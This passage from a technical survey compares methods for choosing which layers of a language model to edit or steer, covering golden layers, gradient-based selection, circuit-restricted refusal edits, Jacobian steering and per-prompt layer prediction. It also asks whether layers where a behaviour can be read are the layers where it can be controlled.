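| Aim of the edit | Variance explained by layer alone | Added by tracing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Give a false answer | 67.7–94.7% | 0.1–0.2 |
| Give the answer that the noised prompt produced | 6.7–75.1% | 0–1.5 |
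| Erase the correct answer | 64.3–92.5% | 0–0.3 |
| Strengthen the correct answer | 38.3–90.5% | 0–1.1 |
| Give the correct answer to the noised prompt | 34.5–69.7% | 0.3–3.2 |

Tracing therefore added at most 3.2 points, for the edit that most resembles tracing. That relationship was statistically significant, but the edit has little practical use because models rarely need to answer prompts with a scrambled subject.

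This comparison slightly undervalues tracing. A regression that includes the layer already accounts for what tracing shows about layers on average, so the added variance measures only what tracing shows about one fact compared with another. Even without the layer in the regression, tracing never explained more than 10.4% of the variance in rewrite scores. The findings also held on a second dataset, on GPT-2 XL, for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, and when Hase and colleagues located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them. The tests covered only short English statements of fact, not behaviours such as refusal, and no model larger than GPT-J.

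### Why the place of storage need not be the place to edit

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers supply. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Suppose layer 5 raises the logit of "Seattle" by 3 and layer 15 contributes nothing to the answer. Tracing will identify layer 5. But an edit could make layer 15 raise the logit of "Chicago" by 5 whenever the subject is the Space Needle. The model would then answer "Chicago", even though layer 5 still stores the original fact. They offer this as a hypothesis and note a difficulty with it. Swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so it should matter where information enters the stream.

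Tracing and editing are also different tasks. Tracing identifies activations that are enough to restore the right answer when the input is noised, whereas an edit has to produce a new answer when the input is intact. The regression results fit this explanation, since tracing helped most when the edit also used the noised prompt.

Tracing also added almost nothing for erasing a fact, where one would expect location to matter most. This may be because the four editing methods can write any content, so they can suppress an answer from any layer by writing something that counts against it, without changing its original source.

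Directional ablation is more limited, because projecting $r$ out of a layer's output matrix has no effect if the layer writes nothing along $r$. The edit therefore has to include layers that write the direction. For this reason, the 2023 objection by Hase and colleagues seems stronger against using tracing to decide where to add something than where to remove something. This follows from the formulas, as they did not test ablation.

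### Golden layers

Edit success depended heavily on which layer was edited and hardly at all on where an individual fact was stored, so a single layer might suit nearly every fact. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) tested this in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, using GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma-3-12B with five sets of facts. They edited each fact at every layer, then compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the whole set. They call that single layer a golden layer if it does about as well as choosing the best layer for each fact.

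In five of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, the difference in rewrite accuracy between the single layer and the best layer per fact was not statistically significant, and in most of the others it was small. The largest differences were on WikiBio, a set of longer biographical statements, where the single layer reached 82.6% on GPT-2 XL and 85.4% on Gemma, compared with 89.0% and 93.0% for the best layer per fact. A layer that worked well on one dataset usually worked well on the others, but that layer differed between models.

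Finding a golden layer by exhaustive search takes a lot of compute, so Datta and colleagues propose a shortcut, Layer Gradient Analysis (LGA). A gradient lists how much the model's loss on a text would change with a small change in each weight. For layer $\ell$, let $g_\ell$ be the gradient for a question with its old answer and $g'_\ell$ the gradient for the same question with the new answer. The score sums their dot product over a small set of facts, and LGA picks the layer with the highest total:

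$$\phi_\ell = \sum_i g_{\ell,i} \cdot g'_{\ell,i}$$

If the two gradients at one layer are (3, 4) and (4, 3), the score is 24. At another layer, the gradients (6, 0) and (0, 6) are longer but score 0 because they are perpendicular. LGA also excludes layers with extreme scores.

Datta and colleagues justify the score by relating it to the size of the edit. The smallest update to a layer's weights that lowers the loss on the new answer by $\delta$ has length of about $\delta / \lVert g'_\ell \rVert$. A dot product can't exceed the product of its vectors' lengths, so for a single fact this update length is at most $\delta G / \phi_\ell$, where $G$ is the largest $\lVert g_\ell \rVert$ at any layer. A high score therefore guarantees that a small update is enough, and small updates should disturb less unrelated knowledge.

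The argument is weaker than it looks, because the exact minimum depends only on $\lVert g'_\ell \rVert$, which one could maximise directly. A positive score also means that a small step towards the new answer makes the old answer more likely, which is an odd property to look for when the aim is to replace that answer. In a test on WikiBio, ranking layers by $\lVert g'_\ell \rVert$ alone gave exactly the same results as LGA on Llama and Gemma. The case for using both gradients therefore depends on GPT-2 XL, where LGA had a much better overall score (0.73 compared with 0.49).

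LGA's practical results are more convincing. The next table shows results on ZSRE, a set of factual questions, using a variant of ROME. Each figure is the unweighted average of four scores: accuracy on the edited question, accuracy on a paraphrase, accuracy on questions that follow from the new fact, and the share of unrelated answers that stay the same. The averages were recalculated from the separate scores because the published overall figures for GPT-2 XL seem to weight them differently.

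| How the layer was chosen | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2 7B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random (mean of three layers) | 72.4% | 83.1% | 70.9% |
| Causal tracing | 78.9% | 85.5% | 75.1% |
| LGA | 80.8% | 86.2% | 78.2% |
| Exhaustive search on a small separate set | 82.9% | 86.4% | 82.6% |

LGA recovered between 62% and 95% of the improvement that exhaustive search achieved over random choice, and causal tracing recovered between 36% and 73%. Tracing beat the random baseline on every model, though three random layers make a rough baseline. This is compatible with the findings of Hase and colleagues, because tracing averaged over many facts can identify a part of the network where edits tend to work, even if it is a poor guide to individual facts.

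On GPT-2 XL, LGA had a higher overall score than tracing in 14 of 15 combinations of dataset and editing method, though the average lead was small. It was also 30 to 60 times faster than exhaustive search, while tracing was sometimes no faster. But SaLEM, an older method that uses only the gradient for the new answer, did better than LGA on GPT-2 XL in all three tests on WikiRecent, a set of recent facts. SaLEM also scored higher than LGA (0.47 to 0.36) when Gemma had to learn longer, unstructured passages.

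The 2023 objection doesn't count for much against LGA, because LGA doesn't try to find where each fact is stored, and Datta and colleagues judged it by the success of actual edits. However, they tested it only on knowledge. To adapt it to behaviour, one could replace the old answer with a response that lacks the behaviour and the new answer with one that shows it, but a layer that suits changing one fact may not suit changing how the model responds to thousands of different requests.

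### Restricting a refusal edit to a circuit

In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) used causal methods to try to make models refuse more requests in a chosen category, such as crime or hate, without refusing harmless ones. They first look for a circuit, a small set of components that the behaviour depends on, and then change only the weights of those components.

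The components are the output channels of the feed-forward parts, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 126,976 eligible ones. Measuring their effects by replacing them one at a time would take that many runs for every pair of texts, so Kasliwal and colleagues estimate the effects from gradients, using a technique called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients.

They run a harmful request followed by the opening of a refusal (the clean run) and the same request followed by the opening of a compliant answer (the corrupted run). Let $M$ be the KL divergence of the model's next-token probabilities from those of the clean run. With $a_u$ for the output of component $u$, its score is roughly

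$$\text{score}(u) \approx (a_u^{\text{corrupted}} - a_u^{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_u}\right|_{k/m}$$

The sum averages the gradient over $m$ points on the way from the clean run to the corrupted one. Using the clean run alone wouldn't work, because $M$ is at its minimum there and every gradient is zero. Kasliwal and colleagues average the absolute scores over many pairs and keep the top 15% or 20% of components across the whole network. No layer has a fixed quota, so the ranking also determines which layers to edit.

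On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the selected components were concentrated in layers 1–6 and in layer 31, the last in the model, with few in between. By contrast, the rule used by Arditi and colleagues chose layer 12 in Llama 3 8B and excluded the last fifth of the network. Kasliwal and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on the early layers, where representations form, and on the final layer, which determines the output.

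The comparison may also have produced the peaks. The two runs end in different words, which the early layers process, and the metric is the next-token distribution, which the last layer affects most directly. Any component that helps continue "I'm sorry" differently from "Sure" would score highly, even if it had no part in the decision to refuse. The components chosen for different categories of harm overlapped far more than expected by chance. The categories may share a refusal mechanism, but the overlap could also arise because they use the same sets of opening phrases.

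For the edit, Kasliwal and colleagues fine-tune one copy of the model to refuse and another to comply, allowing only the selected weights to change. They multiply the difference between the two copies by a strength and add it to the original weights. As controls, they made the same kind of edit to all the feed-forward output weights, and to the lowest-scoring components instead of the highest. Averaging their results over five categories gives these refusal rates, with harmful requests first and harmless ones second:

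| Weights edited | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% / 1.2% | 22.6% / 0.4% |
| All feed-forward output weights | 65.0% / 8.3% | 65.9% / 5.2% |
| Lowest-scoring components | 44.7% / 1.3% | 65.4% / 8.2% |
| Highest-scoring components | 65.0% / 5.6% | 69.0% / 5.6% |

The circuit gave the best results overall, but by a modest margin. On Llama, editing the circuit instead of all the output weights reduced wrongful refusals by less than three points, mostly in the crime category, where they fell from 15.4% to 2.6%. On Gemma, editing the lowest-scoring components raised refusals of harmful requests almost as much as editing the highest-scoring ones, but caused more wrongful refusals. On Llama, editing the lowest-scoring components had much less effect, but Kasliwal and colleagues used the edit strength they had tuned for the circuit. Wrongful refusals were only 1.3%, so a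 stronger edit might have reduced the difference. Each result also comes from a single training run.

The 2023 objection applies directly to this method, because it locates a behaviour and then edits it there. The Llama results suggest that location matters for refusal, while the Gemma results look more like those for facts, where edits succeeded in many places. Neither set of results clearly tests the layer profile, because the masks select individual components. A better test would edit equal numbers of components in the two peaks and in the middle layers, and tune the edit strength separately for each.

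### Scoring pairs of layers

Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, do not look for the place where a behaviour is stored. They measure how strongly a push at one layer, the source, moves activations at a later layer, the target. For a small push $v$, the change at the target is approximately $Jv$, where the Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the target's activations with respect to the source's. The method finds the direction in which a push of length 1 has the largest effect:

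$$v^* = \arg\max_{\lVert v \rVert = 1} \lVert J v \rVert$$

Repeatedly multiplying a random vector by $J^\top J$ and rescaling it finds the direction that $J$ stretches most, without building the full matrix, which would be very large. If $J$ triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, then (1, 1) becomes (9, 1) and then (81, 1), which points almost entirely along the first coordinate. Finding the 12 strongest directions takes about as much compute as 15 runs of the model for each pair of layers. The method needs only one prompt and no contrastive set.

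Because each pair takes so little compute, an experimenter can map every pair in a model. *Power Steering*, a longer post on the method, reports doing this for Qwen3-8B in about 30 minutes on eight A100 GPUs. The map ranks pairs by how far the resulting vectors shift the next-token probabilities, measured by KL divergence, because this was more informative than the size of $Jv$. Pushes at source layers from the early-middle to the late-middle of the network most consistently had large effects. Pushes in the last third had smaller effects, and those in very early layers often produced large shifts with incoherent text. Part of this pattern arose because every push had the same strength, although the length of feed-forward outputs varied about fifty-fold across layers. Scaling each push to 0.35 times the length of the residual stream made the effects more consistent.

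The ranking helped discard weak pairs but did not predict which pairs would change behaviour. Some high-scoring vectors only changed the formatting, or inserted one meaningless token before an ordinary answer. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) suggests a reason. It concludes that curvature, or how sharply the effect of steering changes as the vector changes, depends mostly on the Jacobian of the later layers and much less on the target behaviour. Almost any steering vector may therefore have a large effect at a sensitive layer, and a score based on sensitivity doesn't distinguish a change in the intended behaviour from any other change.

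Ayyub and Strand tested how well their vectors steer behaviour, using seven sets of questions about advanced AI risks. On Qwen3-14B, their vectors steered the model more strongly than those from the contrastive method of Panickssery and colleagues. This result is better evidence for the directions than for the choice of layers. In the corrigibility comparison, they used layers 7 and 32 as the source and target, based on a rule of thumb from earlier work rather than on the map. They also picked the best of 12 vectors by their effect on the evaluation prompts, whereas the contrastive method produced only one.

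The 2023 objection is weak here because pushing on the source layer is the same operation as steering. In one case, the map did lead to a good pair of layers. Qwen3-1.7B-Base usually guessed the answers to short arithmetic problems. A vector from layer 7, computed with layer 25 as its target, made it work through the steps and raised its accuracy from 6% to 90%. But finding that vector involved generating answers for all 378 pairs of layers, so the final choice depended on test results, much as in a layer sweep.

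## Choosing a different layer for each input or task

The methods described so far choose a layer, or a set of layers, once and then use it for every prompt. But the layer that works best on average can still work poorly for many individual prompts. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) argue that any fixed choice has this weakness, because a model may draw on different concepts to show the same behaviour. Earlier studies found that models represent different concepts at different layers. For example, if an experimenter steers a model towards positive reviews, praise for a film may depend on concepts such as acting, and praise for a restaurant on concepts such as flavour.

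### An example where the best layer varies

Gadgil and colleagues build a tiny model to prove that the best layer can depend on the input. The model accepts four inputs, and layer 1 looks up two numbers for each. Layer 2 replaces any negative number with zero. The difference-in-means vector is (1, −6) at layer 1 and (1, 4) at layer 2. The behaviour score rises steadily with layer 2's first output. As the second output increases from zero, the score falls until that output reaches 4, stays level until it reaches 12, and then rises.

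The input (0, −8) scores −1 without steering. Adding the vector at layer 1 gives (1, −14), which layer 2 turns into (1, 0), and the score rises to 1. Adding the vector at layer 2 gives (1, 4), and the score falls to −2. For the input (0, 16), layer 2 is the better choice:

| Input | Score without steering | Steered at layer 1 | Steered at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −32) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| (1, 16) | 1 | 0 | 6 |
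| (0, −8) | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| (0, 16) | −1 | −2 | 4 |
| Average | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

Layer 2 would come out best in a layer sweep, even though steering there moves two of the four inputs in the wrong direction. Choosing the better layer for each input would raise the average to 3.5.

The example works only because the score falls and later rises. If the score were linear in the model's outputs, one layer would be best for all four inputs. Gadgil and colleagues consider a non-linear score realistic because most behaviours have no direct connection to predicting the next token. Still, the proof doesn't establish how much the best layer varies in real models.

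### Best layers in real models

To measure this, Gadgil and colleagues used 13 sets of 1,000 multiple-choice questions on traits such as narcissism and corrigibility. For each question, they took the log-probability of the answer that matches the behaviour minus that of the other answer, at seven steering multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. Steerability is the slope of the best-fit line through those seven points. A slope of 1 means that raising the multiplier by 1 multiplies the odds of the matching answer by about 2.7. A negative slope means that raising the multiplier lowers those odds.

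In Llama 2 7B, the layer with the highest average steerability was 11 or 13 for most behaviours, which agrees well with the sweep by Panickssery and colleagues. But the best layer for an individual question was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed layer in Llama, and 6.5 layers away in the 40-layer Qwen1.5-14B. Using each question's best layer would have raised steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen.

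These percentages probably overstate the advantage. Doubling a vector's length roughly doubles the slope, so an experimenter could get part of the increase at the fixed layer by using a longer vector. The share of questions with a positive slope is a better test, because a longer vector generally can't turn a negative slope positive. The ideal choice also takes the highest of 32 or 40 slopes for each question, and some of those peaks may depend on quirks of wording that nobody could predict.

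### Predicting the layer from the prompt

The ideal choice requires a sweep for each prompt, with the right answer already known. Where to Steer, or W2S, replaces that sweep with a prediction:

1. For each behaviour, sweep all layers on 400 training questions and record the best layer for each question.
2. Convert each question into a list of 3,072 numbers with an OpenAI embedding model, which gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings.
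3. Train a small neural network to predict the best layer from that list, leaving out layers that were never best.
4. For a new prompt, predict the layer and add that layer's vector there.

Gadgil and colleagues tried this with two kinds of vector. One was the ordinary difference-in-means vector, which is the same for every prompt. The other came from a method that Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer*, developed for models that read images, in which a small network computes a separate vector for each input. The table gives steerability first and the share of questions with a positive slope second:

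| Model and vector | Fixed layer | Predicted layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, same vector for all | 1.26 / 75.4% | 1.50 / 84.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, vector for each input | 2.10 / 89.9% | 2.36 / 91.8% |
| Qwen1.5-14B, same vector for all | 1.49 / 83.3% | 1.68 / 85.4% |
| Qwen1.5-14B, vector for each input | 1.89 / 87.5% | 2.07 / 91.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, same vector for all | 0.23 / 52.4% | 0.99 / 78.2% |
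| Qwen3-32B, vector for each input | 0.87 / 77.5% | 0.98 / 79.5% |

The predicted layer did better in every row, but in the two smaller models, adapting the vector at a fixed layer helped more than adapting the layer. On Llama, adapting the vector raised steerability by 0.84, while predicting the layer raised it by 0.24. The improvement on Qwen3-32B was very large, but it was measured against a fixed layer that barely worked and moved only about half the questions in the right direction.

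With the same vector for all inputs, W2S improved steerability by 19% on Llama, only about a third of the gain from an ideal choice of layers, and by 12% on Qwen1.5-14B, about a seventh. On two sets of questions with free-text answers, its predictor picked the best layer only about 45% and 40% of the time.

On average, a question's second-best and third-best layers also beat the fixed layer, but its fourth-best did not, so the fixed layer is already a fairly good choice for a typical question. Gadgil and colleagues used this finding to simplify the training labels, relabelling each question with whichever of its three best layers was most often the best one across the whole training set. This reduced the number of candidate layers from about 24 to 15 on Llama and from 35 to 25 on Qwen1.5-14B. Steerability rose again, to 1.54 and 1.75 respectively, perhaps because the predictor had more examples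 of each layer to learn from.

### New prompts and extra costs

Gadgil and colleagues tested the predictor on prompts unlike its training data by adding a sentence for or against the behaviour, such as "You subscribe to the moral philosophy of deontology," either in the system prompt or before the question. Across the 16 combinations of model, vector and added sentence, W2S improved average steerability by 11% to 47% over the fixed layer. In a few cases the fixed layer had pushed a behaviour the wrong way on average, and W2S reversed this.

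That is good evidence that the predictor still works when the instructions are new, but the questions came from the same sets. W2S trains a separate predictor for each behaviour, and the results don't show how well a predictor would work on a behaviour it wasn't trained on.

There is also less evidence on free text. Gadgil and colleagues used questions about truthfulness and safety, and measured the probabilities of two ready-made answers instead of judging what the model wrote. With the same vector for all inputs, the share of questions with a positive slope rose by 1 to 8 percentage points in the two smaller models. On Qwen3-32B, it rose from 53% to 55% for safety and from 52% to 77% for truthfulness. GPT-5.5's ratings of the fluency, repetition and coherence of generated answers barely changed, but it did not rate whether the answers had become safer or more truthful.

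Running W2S takes little extra time. Training takes less than a minute, and the time per example rose from 2.01 to 2.24 seconds on Llama and from 2.71 to 3.20 seconds on Qwen1.5-14B when all inputs used the same vector. Gadgil and colleagues count no extra time for data collection, since choosing a fixed layer also requires a sweep, which took 7 hours per behaviour on Llama. But this holds only if both sweeps use the same number of questions. Panickssery and colleagues found a clear peak with 50 questions per behaviour, an eighth of the number W2S uses for training.

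W2S also sends each prompt to an outside company's model. Replacing that model with BERT, an older open one, cut the improvement from 19% to 12% on Llama and from 12% to 6% on Qwen1.5-14B.

Choosing several layers for each prompt is harder, because the number of combinations grows quickly. Gadgil and colleagues tried steering at the two layers the predictor ranked highest. With the same vector for all inputs, this raised steerability from 1.50 to 1.75 on Llama, but with a separate vector for each input, steerability fell from 2.36 to 1.19. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore makes the number of layers depend on the prompt too. Its method ranks layers from the prompt's embedding and infers which way to steer. It then runs short steered trials to avoid editing more layers than necessary, though these trials add computation to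 every prompt.

### Choosing layers by task

A coarser approach is to choose layers for each kind of task. In *SafeConstellations*, Maskey, Yadav and colleagues (2025) do this to reduce needless refusals, such as declining to translate "How can I kill a Python process?" into Spanish. They found that a model's activations group mainly by task, and that answered and refused prompts are easier to tell apart within one task than across all tasks.

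For each task, they compute a difference-in-means vector from refused prompts to answered ones, and score each layer by its effectiveness:

$$\text{Eff}_\ell = \frac{\lVert v_\ell \rVert}{\sigma_\ell} \times \text{separation ratio}_\ell$$

Here $\sigma_\ell$ is the spread of the activations within the two clusters, so the first factor is close in spirit to $d'$. The second compares the answered cluster with the refused one, but the appendix that includes it doesn't spell out how to calculate it, and the version in the main text leaves it out. They keep the five places with the highest scores for each task. One of the five was always the output of the final normalisation, after the last layer:

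| Model and task | Layers chosen | Their scores | Score after the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, translation | 14, 15, 18, 20 | 4.6–4.8 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sentiment analysis | 11, 14, 15, 16 | 4.9–5.2 | 19.3 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, decrypting text | 14, 15, 16, 18 | 1.5–1.6 | 5.0 |

The three lists differ, but all contain layers 14 and 15 and the final output. The scores of the other layers are so close, and come from so few prompts (51 to 58 per task), that a different sample could easily change the order. The high score after the last layer is expected because Maskey and colleagues read the activation at the last token of the prompt, where the final output directly determines the first word of the reply, and refusals tend to begin with different words from answers.

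When a prompt arrives, the method identifies its task from the activations and steers only if the task is on a list of harmless ones. To choose layers for that prompt, it divides the distance to the centre of the answered cluster by the distance to the centre of the refused cluster at each layer. If those distances are 6 and 3 at one layer and 4 and 4 at another, the ratios are 2 and 1, so the first layer has priority. The method stores five places to steer for each task and uses the four with the highest ratios, so the prompt only determines which one is left out.

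Perhaps for that reason, the choice of layers made little difference. On 270 test prompts, Llama-3.1-8B needlessly refused 48 without steering and 13 with the full method. Steering only at the final output left 16 refusals, and steering only in the late layers left 17. A gap of three or four prompts could easily be chance. Using fixed layers (15, 20, 25 and 30) left 45 refusals, but that version also dropped the task-specific vectors, so it doesn't isolate the effect of layer choice. The results support using a separate vector for each task much more clearly than using separate layers for each task.

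The method adds about 0.2 seconds to a short response. It also can't process prompts in batches, because each prompt needs its own edit.

### A strength for every layer and token

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, steer at many layers but vary the strength at each one. For every token, a small classifier at each layer estimates how much the activation resembles the unwanted behaviour. Its output $g$, between 0 and 1, multiplies the push:

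$$h \leftarrow h + g\,\alpha v$$

With $\alpha = 2$, a token with $g = 0.9$ at one layer and $g = 0.1$ at another receives pushes of $1.8v$ and $0.2v$, where $v$ is that layer's own vector. If an early push has moved the activation away from the unwanted behaviour, the classifiers at later layers tend to give lower values, which reduces the risk of overshooting. The experimenter can therefore include a layer without steering there at full strength on every prompt.

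The classifiers need only 32 examples of the unwanted behaviour and 32 neutral ones. If a layer's classifier is unreliable, the experimenter can skip that layer or multiply the steering strength by $2A - 1$, where $A$ is the classifier's accuracy (or by zero if $A$ is below one half). An accuracy of 75% therefore halves the strength. Skipping unreliable layers did not improve results for reducing toxic language. When the aim was to avoid the topic of bananas, accuracy varied widely between layers, and Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered only the layers where it was above 75%.

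They compared methods at the lowest toxicity each could reach within the same limits on perplexity and MMLU. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, toxicity fell from 25.5% to 13.7% with ordinary difference-in-means vectors and to 8.6% with the variable strength. On Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 29.4% to 14.2% and 9.8%, respectively. Generating text with the variable strength took 2% to 6% longer than with ordinary steering.

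Since the strength varies by token as well as by layer, these results don't show how much the variation between layers contributed. No layer had especially high values of $g$, so most of the benefit may have come from leaving harmless text alone. Testing a version with one value of $g$ shared by all layers would help separate the two effects.

Varying the steering strength can't make up for steering in the wrong place. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered the feed-forward outputs of Qwen2.5-1.5B with difference-in-means vectors, perplexity rose above 100 whether or not the strength varied.

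### Why facts may need less variation

Datta and colleagues found that, for editing facts, one golden layer came close to the best layer for each fact. This seems to conflict with the 55% and 86% from *Where to Steer*, but part of the difference may come from the measures. Unlike steerability, rewrite accuracy is capped at 100%, so choosing a layer for each fact can't improve it much when a fixed layer already succeeds on nearly every fact.

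A method such as ROME also fits its edit to each fact, whereas an ordinary steering vector is the same for every prompt. An edit that already adapts to the input may have less need for a layer chosen for that input. The W2S results are consistent with this, because using the predicted layer raised steerability by a smaller percentage in all three models when the vector was already specific to the input. On Qwen3-32B, steerability rose by 12% with an input-specific vector and more than quadrupled with a shared one.

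## Does a layer that reveals a behaviour also control it?

Choosing a layer by a probe or a separation score assumes that a layer that reveals a behaviour clearly is also a good place to change it. The $d'$ results suggest that this is often true. But a probe can pick out information that the rest of the model ignores, while an edit succeeds only if later layers, or the matrix that produces the logits, respond to the direction it changes.

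*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) isolates this difference. The experiment adds a direction to the stream at layer 8 and a small unit at layer 10 that promotes an unrelated token when it detects that direction. The direction alone promoted the token by a factor of 1.1, and the unit alone had no effect. Together they promoted it by a factor of 3.5. The direction therefore had little effect on the token unless a later part of the model responded to it.

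### Why the best probe can be a poor steering vector

The best direction for detecting a behaviour can differ from the best direction for steering it, even at the same layer. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions. The behaviour adds 2 to the first coordinate, and the topic of the prompt adds the same random amount to both. A prompt that shows the behaviour might give (5, 3), and one that doesn't might give (6, 6). The first coordinate alone puts them in the wrong order, but the first minus the second is 2 with the behaviour and 0 without it, whatever the topic. The best probe therefore points along (1, −1), while the difference-in-means vector approaches (2, 0) over enough prompts. Adding the probe's direction also lowers the second coordinate, which is unrelated to the behaviour, so part of the change only disturbs the model.

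Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested how much this matters in three text models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used a formula that covers both directions and a range in between:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} v$$

Here $v$ is the difference-in-means vector, $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within each set of contrastive prompts, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ corrects for shared variation, as the probe in the example does, and a very large one gives $v$. Sadeghi and Becker tested directions along this range for probing and steering truthfulness and sentiment. They compared directions at strengths that caused the same KL divergence on neutral sentences, so that no direction could score better just by disrupting the model more. In a sweep over ten depths in each model, the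 best steering direction was at least as close to the difference-in-means end of the range as the best probing direction in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

This result is about directions rather than layers, but it affects how to score a layer. A trained probe can be accurate because of a correction that the steering vector doesn't include. $d'$ avoids that mismatch because it measures separation along the vector the experimenter will add.

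Trained probes can also be accurate at layers where steering has no effect. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, studied prompts with one-token answers, such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," in Gemma-2-2B. Probes classified more than 93% of prompts correctly at every layer, yet steering at early layers had no effect. A classifier with 2,304 dimensions can nearly always find some way to tell two groups apart. Choosing the layer with the most accurate probe worked well for some tasks but not others. For sequences like the days of the week, steering at that layer raised the probability of the target answer by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at another layer. For arithmetic, it raised the probability by 0.113 out of a possible 0.130.

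### Text models in which the best layers agree

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, report the closest match between where a behaviour can be read and where it can be steered. They wanted to steer models towards useful next steps in mathematical solutions. At points where the model was uncertain how to continue, they sampled possible next steps, and GPT-5.6 labelled each one by whether it made progress. They trained a linear probe at depths from 10% to 100% of the network, using 1,600 steps for training and 400 others for testing.

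The probe did best at about 70% of the depth in the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, 60% in the 4-billion model, 70% in the 8-billion model and 80% in the 14-billion model. Steering worked best at about the same depth in each model, measured by how often at least one of four attempts solved a problem, averaged over nine benchmarks. Even if both peaks always fell at 60%, 70% or 80%, all four pairs would match by chance only about once in 81 times, so the agreement is probably not a coincidence for this task.

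The evidence covers only one family of models, and the steering curve may be flawed. Zhang and colleagues add a vector of length 1 or less at every layer. If the residual stream in Qwen3 grows with depth, as it does in Qwen2.5-7B, the same vector is weaker relative to the stream at late layers. This might explain part of the drop in effect near the output, which they attribute to fewer layers remaining to act on the vector.

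Billa found a similar agreement for refusal in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Across eight layers, the separation between harmful and benign requests along the refusal direction correlated at 0.945 with the effect of steering. But both rose with depth, which alone would produce a high correlation. In layers 0 to 2, separation was already 65% to 88%, while steering had no effect or a slightly negative one.

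### Readable information without control

Steering sometimes fails even though the information is easy to read. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied a case from behavioural economics, in which people tend to gamble more after a loss on paper, which they might still recover, and less after a loss they have settled. Walsh and Barkett computed a difference-in-means vector at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B from 756 pairs of prompts about open and settled outcomes. The vector also separated the two kinds of situation on new prompts.

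Adding the vector barely affected how much the model chose to wager, on a scale from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change was zero at every strength. The average wager rose slightly in both directions, by 11.8 francs at a strength of −50 and 7.2 francs at +50. One explanation is that the model doesn't use this distinction when it chooses a wager, in which case steering it at another layer wouldn't help either. Another is that the vector was ineffective at layer 18. When Walsh and Barkett had the model label the situations directly, adding the vector at a strength of 100 raised the share it called settled only from 14.0% to 19.8%. Their main results all come from layer 18, so they can't separate these explanations.

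Smaller pieces of evidence from language models also count against relying on probes:

- The single layer at which Bigelow and colleagues failed to shift emotion ratings with probe weights was one they had chosen for its high probe accuracy.
- *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven kinds of direction, including probe weights and difference-in-means, in models that reuse the same layers several times. The outputs changed, but not in the intended way. The tests were small.
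- *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that activations distinguished factual agreement from mere compliance with the user. Yet a vector computed from both kinds of agreement together could not change one without the other.

### Emotion in models that handle text, sound and images

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared reading and steering at every layer of three omni-modal models, which accept text, audio and images. To test reading, they measured how accurately a probe recognised five emotions at each layer. To test steering, they pushed the stream towards an emotion at one layer at a time, in proportion to the stream's length at that layer, and used a separate classifier to rate the emotion in the generated text.

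Before testing, they set two criteria for concluding that reading and steering follow different patterns across layers: a gap of at least five layers between the peaks in probe accuracy and steering performance, or a correlation below 0.30 between the two curves. All three models met the first criterion, with gaps of 7, 10 and 9 layers. None met the second, as the correlations were 0.45, 0.55 and 0.36. Probe accuracy still gave some indication of which layers steered well, even though it did not peak at the best layer for steering.

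The probes' training may explain part of the gap. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the reading curve shows how well probes trained on audio or images recognised emotion in text. Probes trained and tested on text might be most accurate at a different layer.

Reading accuracy in that model also peaks at the last layer, where no later layers can process an edit. A depth limit like the one Arditi and colleagues used would have excluded that layer. Since Wang and colleagues report that accuracy rose steadily with depth, the best remaining layer would have been 21 or 22, close to the steering peak at 20. The same limit wouldn't have helped with the other two models, whose reading peaks come earlier.

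Steering at four layers (10, 14, 18 and 22) raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.549, while steering only at layer 27, where the probe did best, raised it by 0.021. The headline ratio of 26 comes from this comparison, but it is very uncertain because the effect at layer 27 is indistinguishable from zero. A fairer comparison is with layer 18 alone, where steering raised the probability by 0.152, about seven times as much as at layer 27. The confidence interval for layer 18 also just includes zero, but a larger sweep gave a similar value of 0.194.

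### Speaker groups in speech recognition

In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) studied three speech-recognition models that transcribe some groups of speakers less accurately than others. They pushed the activations for a group with more errors towards those for a group with fewer, and measured whether the share of wrong words fell.

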